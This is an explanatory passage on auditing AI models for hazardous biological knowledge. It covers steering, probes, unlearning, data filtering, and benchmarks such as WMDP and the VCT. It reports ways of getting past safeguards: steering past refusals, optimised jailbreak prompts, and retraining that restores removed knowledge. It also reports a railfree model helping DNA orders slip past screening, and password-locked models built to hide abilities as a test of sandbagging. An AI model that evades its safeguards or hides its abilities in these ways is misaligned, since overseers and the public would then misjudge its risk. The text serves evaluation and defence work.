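Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes:

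*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α steers the model away from the concept. If the behaviour changes, a push in that direction is enough to change it, but the model may not rely on the direction without the push, because a strong push can produce activations that no ordinary text would. If nothing changes, the push may have been too weak or at the wrong layer, or the model may not respond to that direction. Researchers therefore need to try several strengths and check unrelated abilities at each one.

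Shah and colleagues used steering to make their model safer by subtracting the shared direction and rescaling the activations to their original length. At the best setting, the detector classified all of Llama's replies to the harmful requests as safe, and Llama's MMLU score fell slightly. Prompts that an automated search had optimised to defeat refusals succeeded 94% of the time without steering and 50% with it. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, all the optimised prompts succeeded with or without steering.

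Deleting the shared direction from Llama raised the number of safe replies only from 89 to 91, although steering against it had a large effect. An auditor who tried only steering would probably overestimate how much Llama depends on the direction.

The detector in these experiments judged whether a reply was harmful, but nobody checked whether the harmful replies were correct. A detector of harmful text could well flag a plan with a mistake that would make it fail as readily as a sound one. This matters even more when researchers steer a model towards harmful text. Steering can change a model's subject, tone or willingness to answer, but the details still have to come from what the model has learned, which may be wrong. For example, a model steered towards legal language would produce text that read like a contract, but a lawyer would still have to check whether the clauses were enforceable.

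Steering may also make the content worse. Llama's MMLU score tended to fall as steering got stronger, so heavily steered text may contain errors that the model would not otherwise make. Steering past a refusal can still be useful because it may show what a model would write if it did not refuse, but specialists would then have to judge the result.

### Swapping activations between inputs

In a swap, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and "Rome" when asked for the capital of Italy. Researchers save the activations at the word "Italy", then run the France question again and replace the activations at "France" with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activations carried information that it used to choose its answer.

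An intervention that changes the model's answer to one the researchers predicted in advance gives more specific evidence than a drop in performance. A deletion that makes the model stop answering "Paris" might simply have damaged the model.

Copying all the activations at a word transfers everything they encode, including spelling and tone, so the two inputs should differ as little as possible. Researchers can also swap only the part that lies in the probe's direction. If *h*₁ comes from the question they want to change and *h*₂ from the other one, the new activations are

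*h*₁′ = *h*₁ + ((*h*₂ − *h*₁)·*v*)*v*

In the two-number example, transferring this part from the anthrax text to the gardening text changes the gardening text's activations from (0.2, 0.9) to (1.4, 0.3). The probe's score rises from −1 to 2, the same as the anthrax text's score, and the part of the activations at right angles to *v* doesn't change. The size of the change comes from a real text, whereas in steering the researcher chooses it.

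A swap may have no effect because the model does not use those activations. The model may also have already copied the information to a later word, or have a second source for it, so that the original information still determines the answer. Swapping at several words and layers together can detect some of these cases. A successful swap is evidence only about the inputs tested. For example, a model that uses a direction to name a capital city may not use it to plan a journey there.

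### Right answers that the model does not write

*Inside-Out*, the study of factual questions described earlier, measured knowledge of each question by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Gekhman and colleagues scored answers "internally" with their probe and "externally" with signals from the model's output.

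The study compared the probe with three external scores. Two measured how likely the model was to write an answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was the probability that the model would reply "True" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. The probe ranked answers better than the best of these scores, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

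One question asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put the right answer first in three pairs, while the probe did so in all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

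The earlier figure of 9% was for right answers that the probe recognised but the model never wrote. It falls to 7.2% when the count includes only answers to which the model also assigned a probability below 1%. The model might have written some of these answers if the questions had been worded differently, since all 1,000 attempts at each question used the same wording, or if it had been trained further.

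Asking a model to judge answers worked better than either measure of how likely it was to write them, for every model and type of question. A user who already has a candidate answer in mind can therefore get some of the knowledge missing from the model's ordinary answers. This was especially true of Llama, which explains its small gap.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested how much of the hidden knowledge they could use. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they wrote the most likely word at each step. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to any set of samples that lacked it.

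For some questions, it might be easy to supply the right answer for a probe to rank. The study covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and anyone could compile a list of record labels. But a complicated task has too many possible sets of instructions to list. The study's probe judged only single facts, so it is an open question whether a probe could recognise a correct set of instructions.

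### Refused information

A model may also not state what it represents because it refuses to answer. Yang and colleagues' lens recovered single hazardous words from models as they refused. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tried to recover numbers from three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. The models often refused to estimate attributes such as the average IQ of a country's people or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation.

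The researchers bypassed the refusals and recorded the numbers the models gave. They then trained probes to predict those numbers from the activations produced by a neutral mention of the country or occupation. For countries' average IQ, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the models' answers exceeded 0.8. Correlations for occupations were mostly around 0.7 in the largest model, with some above 0.9, and were lower in the two smaller models. Probes also did worse on political figures and invented names. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each comes from the layer that did best.

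The labels were the models' own answers, and many of the attributes are ill-defined or impossible to measure. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means that the probe could predict what the model would say, whether or not it was true. A high correlation also does not require the probe's predictions to match the model's answers, since a probe that always predicted half the model's answer would have a correlation of 1.

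Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, which had not yet learned to refuse. For many attributes, these probes worked about as well on the later versions trained to refuse. Refusal training had evidently left much of the underlying information in place.

To test whether the models used this information, Shrivastava and Holtzman had them compare pairs of countries or occupations and derived rankings from the results. For occupations, the rankings by IQ and by share of women both correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions in the largest model. They conclude that the models actively use what the probes detect, but the evidence supports a weaker claim because they did not change the activations. A model could base its comparisons on one signal while the probe detects another that is correlated with it.

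Shrivastava and Holtzman decoded one number at a time, and they note that they did not test more qualitative information that models refuse to give, such as how to carry out a harmful task. A probe that predicts a single number for each occupation is no evidence that a model could give a whole procedure if it did not refuse.

### Requests that a model represents better than it describes

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a similar gap in ordinary requests. They studied "capability requirements", meaning what a user's request calls for, not what a model can do. They labelled each request by whether it needed outside information, needed calculation or other processing, and would change something in the world, such as by making a booking.

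Researchers trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests, before the model had written anything. When asked to classify the requests themselves, with the labels explained and four examples provided, the same models got all three right only 54% to 69% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong for 29.6% of requests, and the reverse was true for 3.6%.

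Part of the probes' success came from the wording of the requests. Classifiers that used only the text were right 83% to 86% of the time. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading words, such as one that mentioned a "Current Stock" report but already gave the stock figure it asked for. On these, the probes' accuracy fell to 58%–62%, though the text classifiers did much worse, at 36%–39%.

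The comparison between the probes and the models' own answers is uneven because the probes learned the labels from 1,600 examples, while the models saw only four. Some labelling rules were also specific to the study, such as counting "Find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user clearly meant to book one. A model could understand such a request and still label it incorrectly. Llama's answers were almost as accurate as the probe's on whether a request would change something (98.0% vs. 99.2%), but much less accurate on whether it needed outside information (78.8% vs. 97.3%). Choo and colleagues accept that other prompts or further training might narrow the gap. They did not test whether the models use the signal when they choose a tool, which would require changing the activations and seeing whether the choice changed.

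## When tests find nothing in a filtered or unlearned model

Suppose the developer of Model M responds to the two warning signs by training the model further to remove the dangerous knowledge. The model then answers 30% of the dangerous-knowledge questions correctly, down from 80%, where guessing would give 25%. The official could not tell from this score alone whether the problem is solved, because the model may have lost the knowledge, may still have it but no longer write it, or may be so damaged by the training that it fails at many other things too. Even if the model has lost the knowledge, it may be able to look it up.

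### Unlearning and its usual checks

Researchers often test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts wrote the questions to cover fairly harmless knowledge related to weapons. One of the 1,273 biology questions is about which virus-based gene carriers work in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist might also want to know.

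The creators of WMDP also published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, explain how it works. RMU needs one collection of hazardous text and one of ordinary text. At a chosen layer, training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random point and holds those for ordinary text close to their old values. It does this by lowering the penalty

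‖*h*′(hazardous) − *c*·*u*‖² + α‖*h*′(ordinary) − *h*(ordinary)‖²

where *h* is the activations before training, *h*′ is the activations after it, *u* is a random direction of length 1, *c* sets how far away the random point is, and α sets how much the ordinary text counts.

In the two-number example, *u* might be (0.6, −0.8) and *c* might be 5, which puts the random point at (3, −4). The anthrax text's activation starts at (1.5, 0.5), so the penalty is 1.5² + 4.5² = 22.5, and training moves the activation towards (3, −4). The gardening text has no penalty as long as its activation stays at (0.2, 0.9). Later layers then receive activations for the anthrax text that they were not trained to handle, and the model's answers about anthrax get worse.

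If this training succeeded completely, all hazardous text would have identical activations at the chosen layer, and nobody could read anything from them. Some differences will probably remain, though, and the penalty does not apply to earlier layers.

Developers usually check whether filtering or unlearning worked in two ways. The model's accuracy on WMDP should fall towards 25% while its accuracy on a general test such as MMLU stays the same. Linear probes on the model's layers should also no longer pick out the right option.

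RMU does not always pass the first check. Atil and colleagues scored models on a scale from 0 to 1 that rises with lower WMDP accuracy and higher MMLU accuracy. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but changed the scores of three other open models of similar size by no more than 0.01. Better settings might have helped RMU, since Atil and colleagues had a limited computing budget and were promoting their own method. Still, a developer's statement that it applied RMU is not evidence that the model lost anything.

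A large drop on WMDP can also come from general damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested four unlearning methods, including RMU, with harmless questions built around keywords from the hazardous text. The researchers report that a language model judge gave the unlearned models' answers the lowest possible mark, 1 out of 10, on 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them. Many of the low-scoring answers were incomplete or gibberish. On a second set of questions about broader topics, the figure was as high as 98.7%, but this isn't a typical failure rate because the researchers had trained another model to find questions that the unlearned models would fail.

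An auditor should read some of Model M's wrong answers as well as count them. If the model answers a question about viruses with gibberish, the auditor can't tell whether it still has the information, and further training might repair the damage.

### Text decoded from an unlearned model

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that unlearned models often keep the information they were meant to forget and only stop writing it. They first prove that this is possible. A language model's last step multiplies the final activations by a matrix to give every word in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. With only two words, scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 8 and 6. A direction in the activations that raises all the scores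 equally can therefore carry information without affecting the output. The proof doesn't show that any particular unlearning method has this result, so the researchers also ran experiments.

Researchers removed the answer options from the WMDP biology questions and tested versions of the open model Zephyr-7B produced by four unlearning methods. For each layer, they trained a separate copy of the model's last step, called a decoder, to write the correct answers from that layer's activations, and kept the rest of the model fixed. They then used another language model to rate how much hazardous knowledge the decoders' answers contained.

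The decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from models treated with two other methods, SimNPO and NPO, even though RMU had looked best on the multiple-choice questions. The RMU model got 31.2% right, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO (figures from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers). RMU had also done well in its creators' tests with linear probes. The decoders recovered information from the SimNPO and NPO models too, although those models' own written answers revealed almost nothing.

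Multiple-choice tests and decoders can disagree because a model fails a multiple-choice question whenever something disrupts its ranking of the four options. In a similar experiment on news articles, a model treated with NPO answered 2004 when asked for the year of a celebrity's stag party, but a decoder on one of its earlier layers gave the correct year, 2005.

However, the decoders may have learned some of the answers' content in training. The researchers trained them on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, which is about 1,000 and 250 questions if they used the whole biology set. A decoder for Zephyr-7B has about 130 million weights, one for each pairing of an activation with a vocabulary word. It could easily learn which technical terms tend to appear in WMDP answers, and a judge that gives partial credit might reward an answer for using them. Several questions may also concern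 the same virus or laboratory method, so an answer from the training set could help with a question in the test set.

Three controls would show how much of the recovered text came from the unlearned model:

- Researchers could train the same decoder on a model that had never seen the hazardous text. Its score there would show what a decoder can achieve from the training questions and ordinary biology, and only a higher score on the unlearned model would count as a leak.
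- They could pair each training question with the answer to a different question, much like the control tasks for probes. This would show how much credit the judge gives to text that merely sounds like a WMDP answer.
- They could put all the questions on a given virus or method into either the training set or the test set, so that no topic appeared in both.

Reisizadeh and colleagues describe none of these controls. Their results show that a decoder trained on WMDP answers can write better answers than some unlearned models, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowledge left in the models.

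The comparison between methods is more convincing, since every decoder had the same training questions. But RMU may have done worse simply because it leaves the layers before the chosen one almost unchanged, so decoders on those layers would read nearly the same activations as in the original model. This kind of leak would matter for a model whose weights anyone can download, although training a decoder would still take hundreds of correct answers. Customers of an online service can't attach a decoder.

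Retraining is another common way to look for hidden knowledge, but it can also teach the model that knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how closely models could continue news articles they were meant to forget. The original model scored 56.3, and unlearning with SimNPO lowered this to 13.9. After brief retraining on a small part of the same material, the score rose to 78.9. Recovering hidden knowledge can't explain a score above the original model's, so the retraining must have taught the model some of the text.

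### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of its training

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. Evo 2 is a model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval to find out how well this worked. The tests measure how well a model predicts the sequences of viruses that infect humans, the effects of mutations on such viruses, and how deadly influenza strains are to mice.

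Brief further training on viral sequences restored some of the missing ability. After training on most species in a genus, Evo 2 soon predicted the sequences of a held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The ability carried over less well to more distant relatives. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the prediction error (measured as perplexity) fell by about 20% in one virus family but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In another family, it did not fall significantly.

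Wei and colleagues tested predictions about mutations by comparing a model's ranking of mutated viruses with rankings from laboratory measurements. They also trained linear probes to predict the measurements from the activations of the unmodified Evo 2. As a control, they did the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model not trained on DNA sequences.

| Prediction | Correlation with measurements | Variance explained |
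|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, Evo 2's own output | 0.034 | 0.1% |
| Mutation effects, Evo 2's output after further training | 0.164 | 2.7% |
| Mutation effects, probe on unmodified Evo 2 | 0.159 | 2.5% |
| Mutation effects, probe on Llama | about 0.10 | about 1% |
| Deadliness in mice, probe on unmodified Evo 2 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Deadliness in mice, probe on Llama | about 0.26 | about 7% |

The Llama correlations are calculated from the paper's statement that Evo 2 did 52.8% better on mutations and 77% better on deadliness. The last column is the correlation squared.

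Evo 2's output was almost useless for ranking mutations, so anyone who tested only the output would have concluded that the filter had worked. But a probe on the model before further training did about as well as the output did afterward. Further training also hardly improved the probes. Wei and colleagues reasonably conclude that much of the predictive signal was already in Evo 2's activations. The model may have learned general patterns from other organisms' DNA that also apply to viruses.

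Some of the probes' success had nothing to do with Evo 2's training. In the control, a probe on Llama, a model of ordinary text, reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation on both tasks, probably by using simple properties of the sequences, such as their length or repeated letters. The deadliness result is less certain than the mutation result. The researchers fitted each probe to only 37 influenza records, tested it on 332 others, and reported the result from the layer that did best on the test. Some of the test strains may also have been close relatives of the training strains.

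In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post about the study, Wei, Siegel and Henderson put the correlation for mutations at around 0.2 and call it "far too low for reliable malicious use". At that level, the predictions would explain only 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in the measured ranks. Using them would reduce errors by only about 2%, on average, compared with guessing the middle rank every time. If the predictions and measurements both followed a bell curve, the model would put two mutations in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

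Evo 2 therefore retained some predictive information despite the filter, but that information was weak and gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere. ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses, ranked mutations about as well.

### A language model trained without the hazardous text

Filtering held up better in a language model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the training data and some on a filtered version. The stronger filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. A weaker version used a second classifier late in training to put some harmless documents back.

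The researchers left out WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 biology questions, the unfiltered model got 43.2% right and the two filtered models got 34.7% and 33.9%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the filtered models scored at about chance level. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, so a general loss of ability can't explain their lower biology scores.

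O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the models were bad at multiple-choice tests in general. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on WMDP, so the gap between them did not change.

The team then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, redirects the activations for hazardous text.

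Retraining on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology gave a cleaner comparison. The filtered models' WMDP scores did not rise, but the circuit-breaking models quickly began answering the questions again. Those articles are very unlikely to have taught the circuit-breaking models the answers, so the models almost certainly still had the knowledge. The same test on Model M would take few resources and would avoid the problem with retraining on hazardous material, which could teach the model the answers.

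The filtered models' resistance to retraining has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens of retraining is not much, and that someone able to retrain a model briefly could probably do so for much longer. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and weaker than other open models of the same size.

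Filtering worked much better here than in Evo 2, perhaps because the models had to learn different kinds of things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents. A virus left out of the training data shares many sequences with related viruses, but a paper on one laboratory method may not contain the facts needed to answer a question about another.

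### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtered models can still use information in their prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered them once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

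The test with abstracts was easy by design. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand, and each question still came with four answer options. A model that can find one fact in a paragraph may be unable to combine twenty papers into a plan, or to detect that two of them contradict each other. The result still shows that a model can answer a question about hazardous biology without having learned the answer in training.

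A low score on a knowledge test is mainly evidence of how a model performs without outside information. A product with web search can fetch facts that its model lacks, so it may still answer correctly. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the model is likely to offer limited uplift when a person could use the same search tool directly.

The model would still help if it found better sources than its user would, or if it explained or combined sources correctly. But a model that learned little about a subject in training may choose poor search terms or accept a wrong claim. Filtering could therefore reduce the help a product gives even with search switched on, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test this. If Model M's product will include web search, the official needs test results with search switched on.

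## Reading a benchmark score on dangerous knowledge

Model M answered 80% of the test questions correctly before its developer tried to remove the dangerous knowledge. This score could overstate the model's knowledge, because some correct answers may have come from luck or clues in the test. It could also understate that knowledge, because testers may not have seen the model's best performance.

### What the tests ask

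In the simplest tests, such as WMDP with its four options per question, a model has to recognise the correct answer. Troubleshooting tests describe an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph, and the model must give the cause or the remedy. In design tests, the model must produce something such as a DNA sequence or a program for a laboratory robot, and software can often check whether the result meets the specification. In a few recent tests, the model is given the records of a research project and must decide which experiment should come next.

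| Task | Harmless example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an answer | Which of these four organisms makes bread rise? | The model can pick out a fact when it sees it |
| Troubleshoot | Why did this loaf collapse in the oven? | The model can connect a symptom with a cause |
| Design | Write a recipe for a gluten-free loaf that weighs 500 grams | The model can meet the requirements that the test checks |
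| Choose the next experiment | Three loaves have failed. What should the baker change first? | The model can judge which information is most worth having |

A good score on one kind of test, or in one field, may not carry over to another. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for life scientists, matched or beat the general-purpose GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical test in its safety evaluation except one on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had not specifically trained the model on virology.

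### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, addresses that exception. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions miss much of what makes laboratory work succeed. Researchers have to interpret ambiguous results and decide what to do next, which they learn more from lab meetings and hallway conversations than from textbooks. The VCT's questions therefore cover practical problems, such as growing viruses and cells, and many include images. They concern methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material. Each question comes with a list of statements, and a model gets the mark only if it selects all the correct ones and no others.

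Götting and colleagues introduced the test in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025). Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions in their own specialities.

Models have improved since then. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than any of the experts scored. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the next model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for an early version of the model that OpenAI released in November, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline in that report is 21.6%.

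All-or-nothing marking turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in score, so a score three times as high doesn't make GPT-6.2 Astra three times as good at virology as a virologist. Suppose every question had five statements and errors were independent. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right, while someone who judged 91% correctly would get 62%. The virologists who average 22% presumably still run experiments that work in their own laboratories, where they can look at a sample again, ask a colleague or repeat a step.

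### Correcting a score for guessing

Guessing helps very little on the VCT, since a random choice on five statements would be right once in 32 tries. It helps much more on a test with four options. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its score *s* will be

*s* = *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75

Corrected for guessing, Model M's score of 80% becomes (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or 73%. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 73 from knowledge and get another 7 right by luck. Its score of 30% after unlearning becomes 7%.

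Correcting for guessing matters most for low scores. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering appears to have cut the WMDP biology score by about a fifth, from 43.2% to 34.7% or 33.9%. The corrected scores are 24%, 13% and 12%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's knowledge of the tested material.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that could always rule out two options but had to guess between the other two would score 50%, which the formula would convert to knowing a third of the answers. That figure might fairly summarize its partial knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model could write out a third of the answers unaided.

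An official would also need to know how many questions there were. On a 100-question test, a model that guessed every answer would typically score within about 4 points of 25%, so 30% could easily be luck. On all 1,273 of WMDP's biology questions, the typical deviation is only 1.2 points, and guessing would almost never produce 30%. Something other than luck must explain that score, though not necessarily knowledge of biology.

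### Clues in the questions

Test writers often make the right option longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones, and a model can learn to pick it without understanding the question. Evaluators can check for this by showing a model the options without the question. O'Brien and colleagues did this and, as a result, dropped almost a third of WMDP's biology questions.

SecureBio has written a version of the VCT with fewer such shortcuts. It found that the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both tests, so the shortcuts it removed probably contributed little to the model's score on the original.

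*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on laboratory decisions in chemistry and materials science that depended on photographs, instrument readings and other evidence. As a similar check, it replaced the images in 100 of the questions with images from other experiments. The average score of eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the models used the images but still earned about half of their marks with the wrong ones. The test gives partial credit, so an answer that suits many similar experiments could earn marks without fitting the one in the question.

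### Answers that a model has seen before

A model's training data may contain the test questions or the papers they came from, a problem known as contamination. WMDP is public, so it could easily be in a new model's training data. Suppose a fifth of the test was in Model M's training data and the model got all of those questions right. It would then have needed only 75% on the rest to reach 80% overall. If half had been in the training data, it would have needed only 60%.

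A contaminated score is still informative, because a model that has memorised a dangerous fact can tell it to somebody. But a memorised answer is poor evidence of how the model would do on questions the test left out, and no evidence that it can work out something new.

The problem is worse for tests that use published research to measure reasoning. MedChemBench, OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test, measures how well models predict experimental results published in 117 papers and patents. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the models may have already seen these sources. A model that seems to predict a result might therefore be remembering it.

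Using unpublished results avoids this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, which uses 21 results from experiments that seven academics ran in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet shared publicly. The model estimates how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. But 21 results is a small sample. If the model made one yes-or-no prediction for each, random guessing would get at least 14 right about one time in ten.

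### Whether the test measures the ability in its name

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found problems with how the benchmarks defined the ability being tested, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

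One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles awkward ones. Tests of dangerous knowledge can have the same weakness. Good exam questions have short, settled answers, but someone with a practical problem may first have to work out what to ask. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues object that most biology benchmarks use narrow knowledge questions, while real research is often ambiguous.

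A score on separate questions also doesn't measure how errors accumulate over a task. A model that got 90% of individual questions right would complete a task of 20 such steps only 12% of the time if it had to get every step right on the first attempt. A real user might do better by noticing mistakes and trying again, or worse if an early mistake goes unnoticed and ruins the later steps.

Test writers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and models tend to be good at these. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models did best, and better than human experts, on well-documented tasks that mostly involved code. They were closer to expert level on tasks that called for biological creativity. SecureBio then tried one of the coding tasks in a real laboratory, using a commercial robot and OpenAI's o4-mini-high model. The scripts assembled DNA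 as intended, which is good evidence that the computer score was meaningful for that task. But a human assistant had given the model the kit's instructions, the locations of the reagents and live photographs of the robot, so the result doesn't show that the model could have run the experiment without help.

An average can hide the same difference between tasks. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 83.3% on MedChemBench. Infobae reports that the model earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecular structures, but only about half of the credit for choosing compounds and predicting their measured properties. Those last two tasks would be more useful to a chemist, and a reader who saw only the overall score would overestimate how well the model does them.

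Experts who used GPT-6.2 Astra freely also saw a weakness that its VCT score would not suggest. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted by Turner, two specialists in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version trained not to refuse. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. They were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, so a more knowledgeable user might have got further.

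### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Scores can also be too low, most obviously when the model refuses to answer and the evaluator marks the refusal as wrong. SecureBio has a companion test to the VCT about pathogens that specialists consider especially open to misuse. It found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test's questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, yet both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

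SecureBio therefore also calculates scores that leave out the refused questions. This is better than marking them wrong, but it doesn't show how the model would have done on those questions. Suppose a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 7 right. Its score is 7% with refusals marked wrong and 70% with refusals left out. If it had answered all 100, it could have scored anywhere from 7% to 97%. The 70% may be a poor estimate of that score, because the questions it answered may be easier or harder than the ones it refused.

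Some refusals contain useful answers. SecureBio describes a task on using protein-design software that GPT-5.5 refused in every run. It still earned marks because it suggested a safer alternative that met many of the task's requirements. Scoring each refusal as zero would have understated what a user could learn from the reply.

The simplest remedy is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which evaluators call "railfree" or "helpful-only". SecureBio explains that these versions lack both the filters around the model and the model's learned refusals. The effect on the score depends on the test. On the VCT questions they answered, the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested scored between about 59% and 62%, regardless of their safeguards.

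On a test of getting DNA orders past the safety checks of companies that make DNA, the railfree version scored 69.8%, while all the versions with the public product's safeguards refused every request. An early version with only the outside filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused everything. The 69.8% score applies to someone who steals the railfree version or defeats the safeguards, while an ordinary customer would have got a refusal every time.

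### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Even a model that doesn't refuse can do worse in a test than in use. Infobae notes that each answer in MedChemBench was a single attempt without tools or feedback. A real user can ask again, look things up and tell the model what went wrong.

Repeated attempts help only a user who can tell which answer is right. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A programmer can run all five programs and keep the one that works, but someone with five different explanations for a failed experiment might have to spend weeks testing them. An auditor should ask for a score from several attempts when answers are easy to check, and be more cautious about using one when checking is slow or expensive.

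### Bringing out ability by further training

Evaluators can also train a model on the kind of task they want to measure. To test whether this reveals hidden abilities, they need a model that has an ability but doesn't show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by training each one to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would see poor results, but the researchers knew how well the model could do.

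They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few good worked examples were often enough to recover it fully, and so few examples could hardly have taught the skill from scratch. Training on one skill could also unlock others, even some locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better attempts, still often worked when the researchers had no worked examples and could only score the model's attempts.

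These results are a good reason for evaluators to include further training in a serious test. The researchers warn that this training may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, as could happen if a model were better than its human testers. The locks were also artificial, so an ability that a model fails to show for some other reason may be harder to bring out.

OpenAI applied the same idea to a release decision. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, to do as well as it could on biological and cybersecurity tasks. The trained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models of the time.

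Some of the trained model's ability may have come from the training itself, as can happen when researchers retrain an unlearned model. This hardly mattered for the gpt-oss decision, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model too, and the resulting ability is dangerous either way. The study only estimates the worst case, since an attacker might have better training material than OpenAI's team or find a better method. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because the study contributed to its decision to publish the model. Finally, the study compares the model with the open models of August 2025, which newer ones have overtaken.

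### Knowing the biology and choosing the experiment

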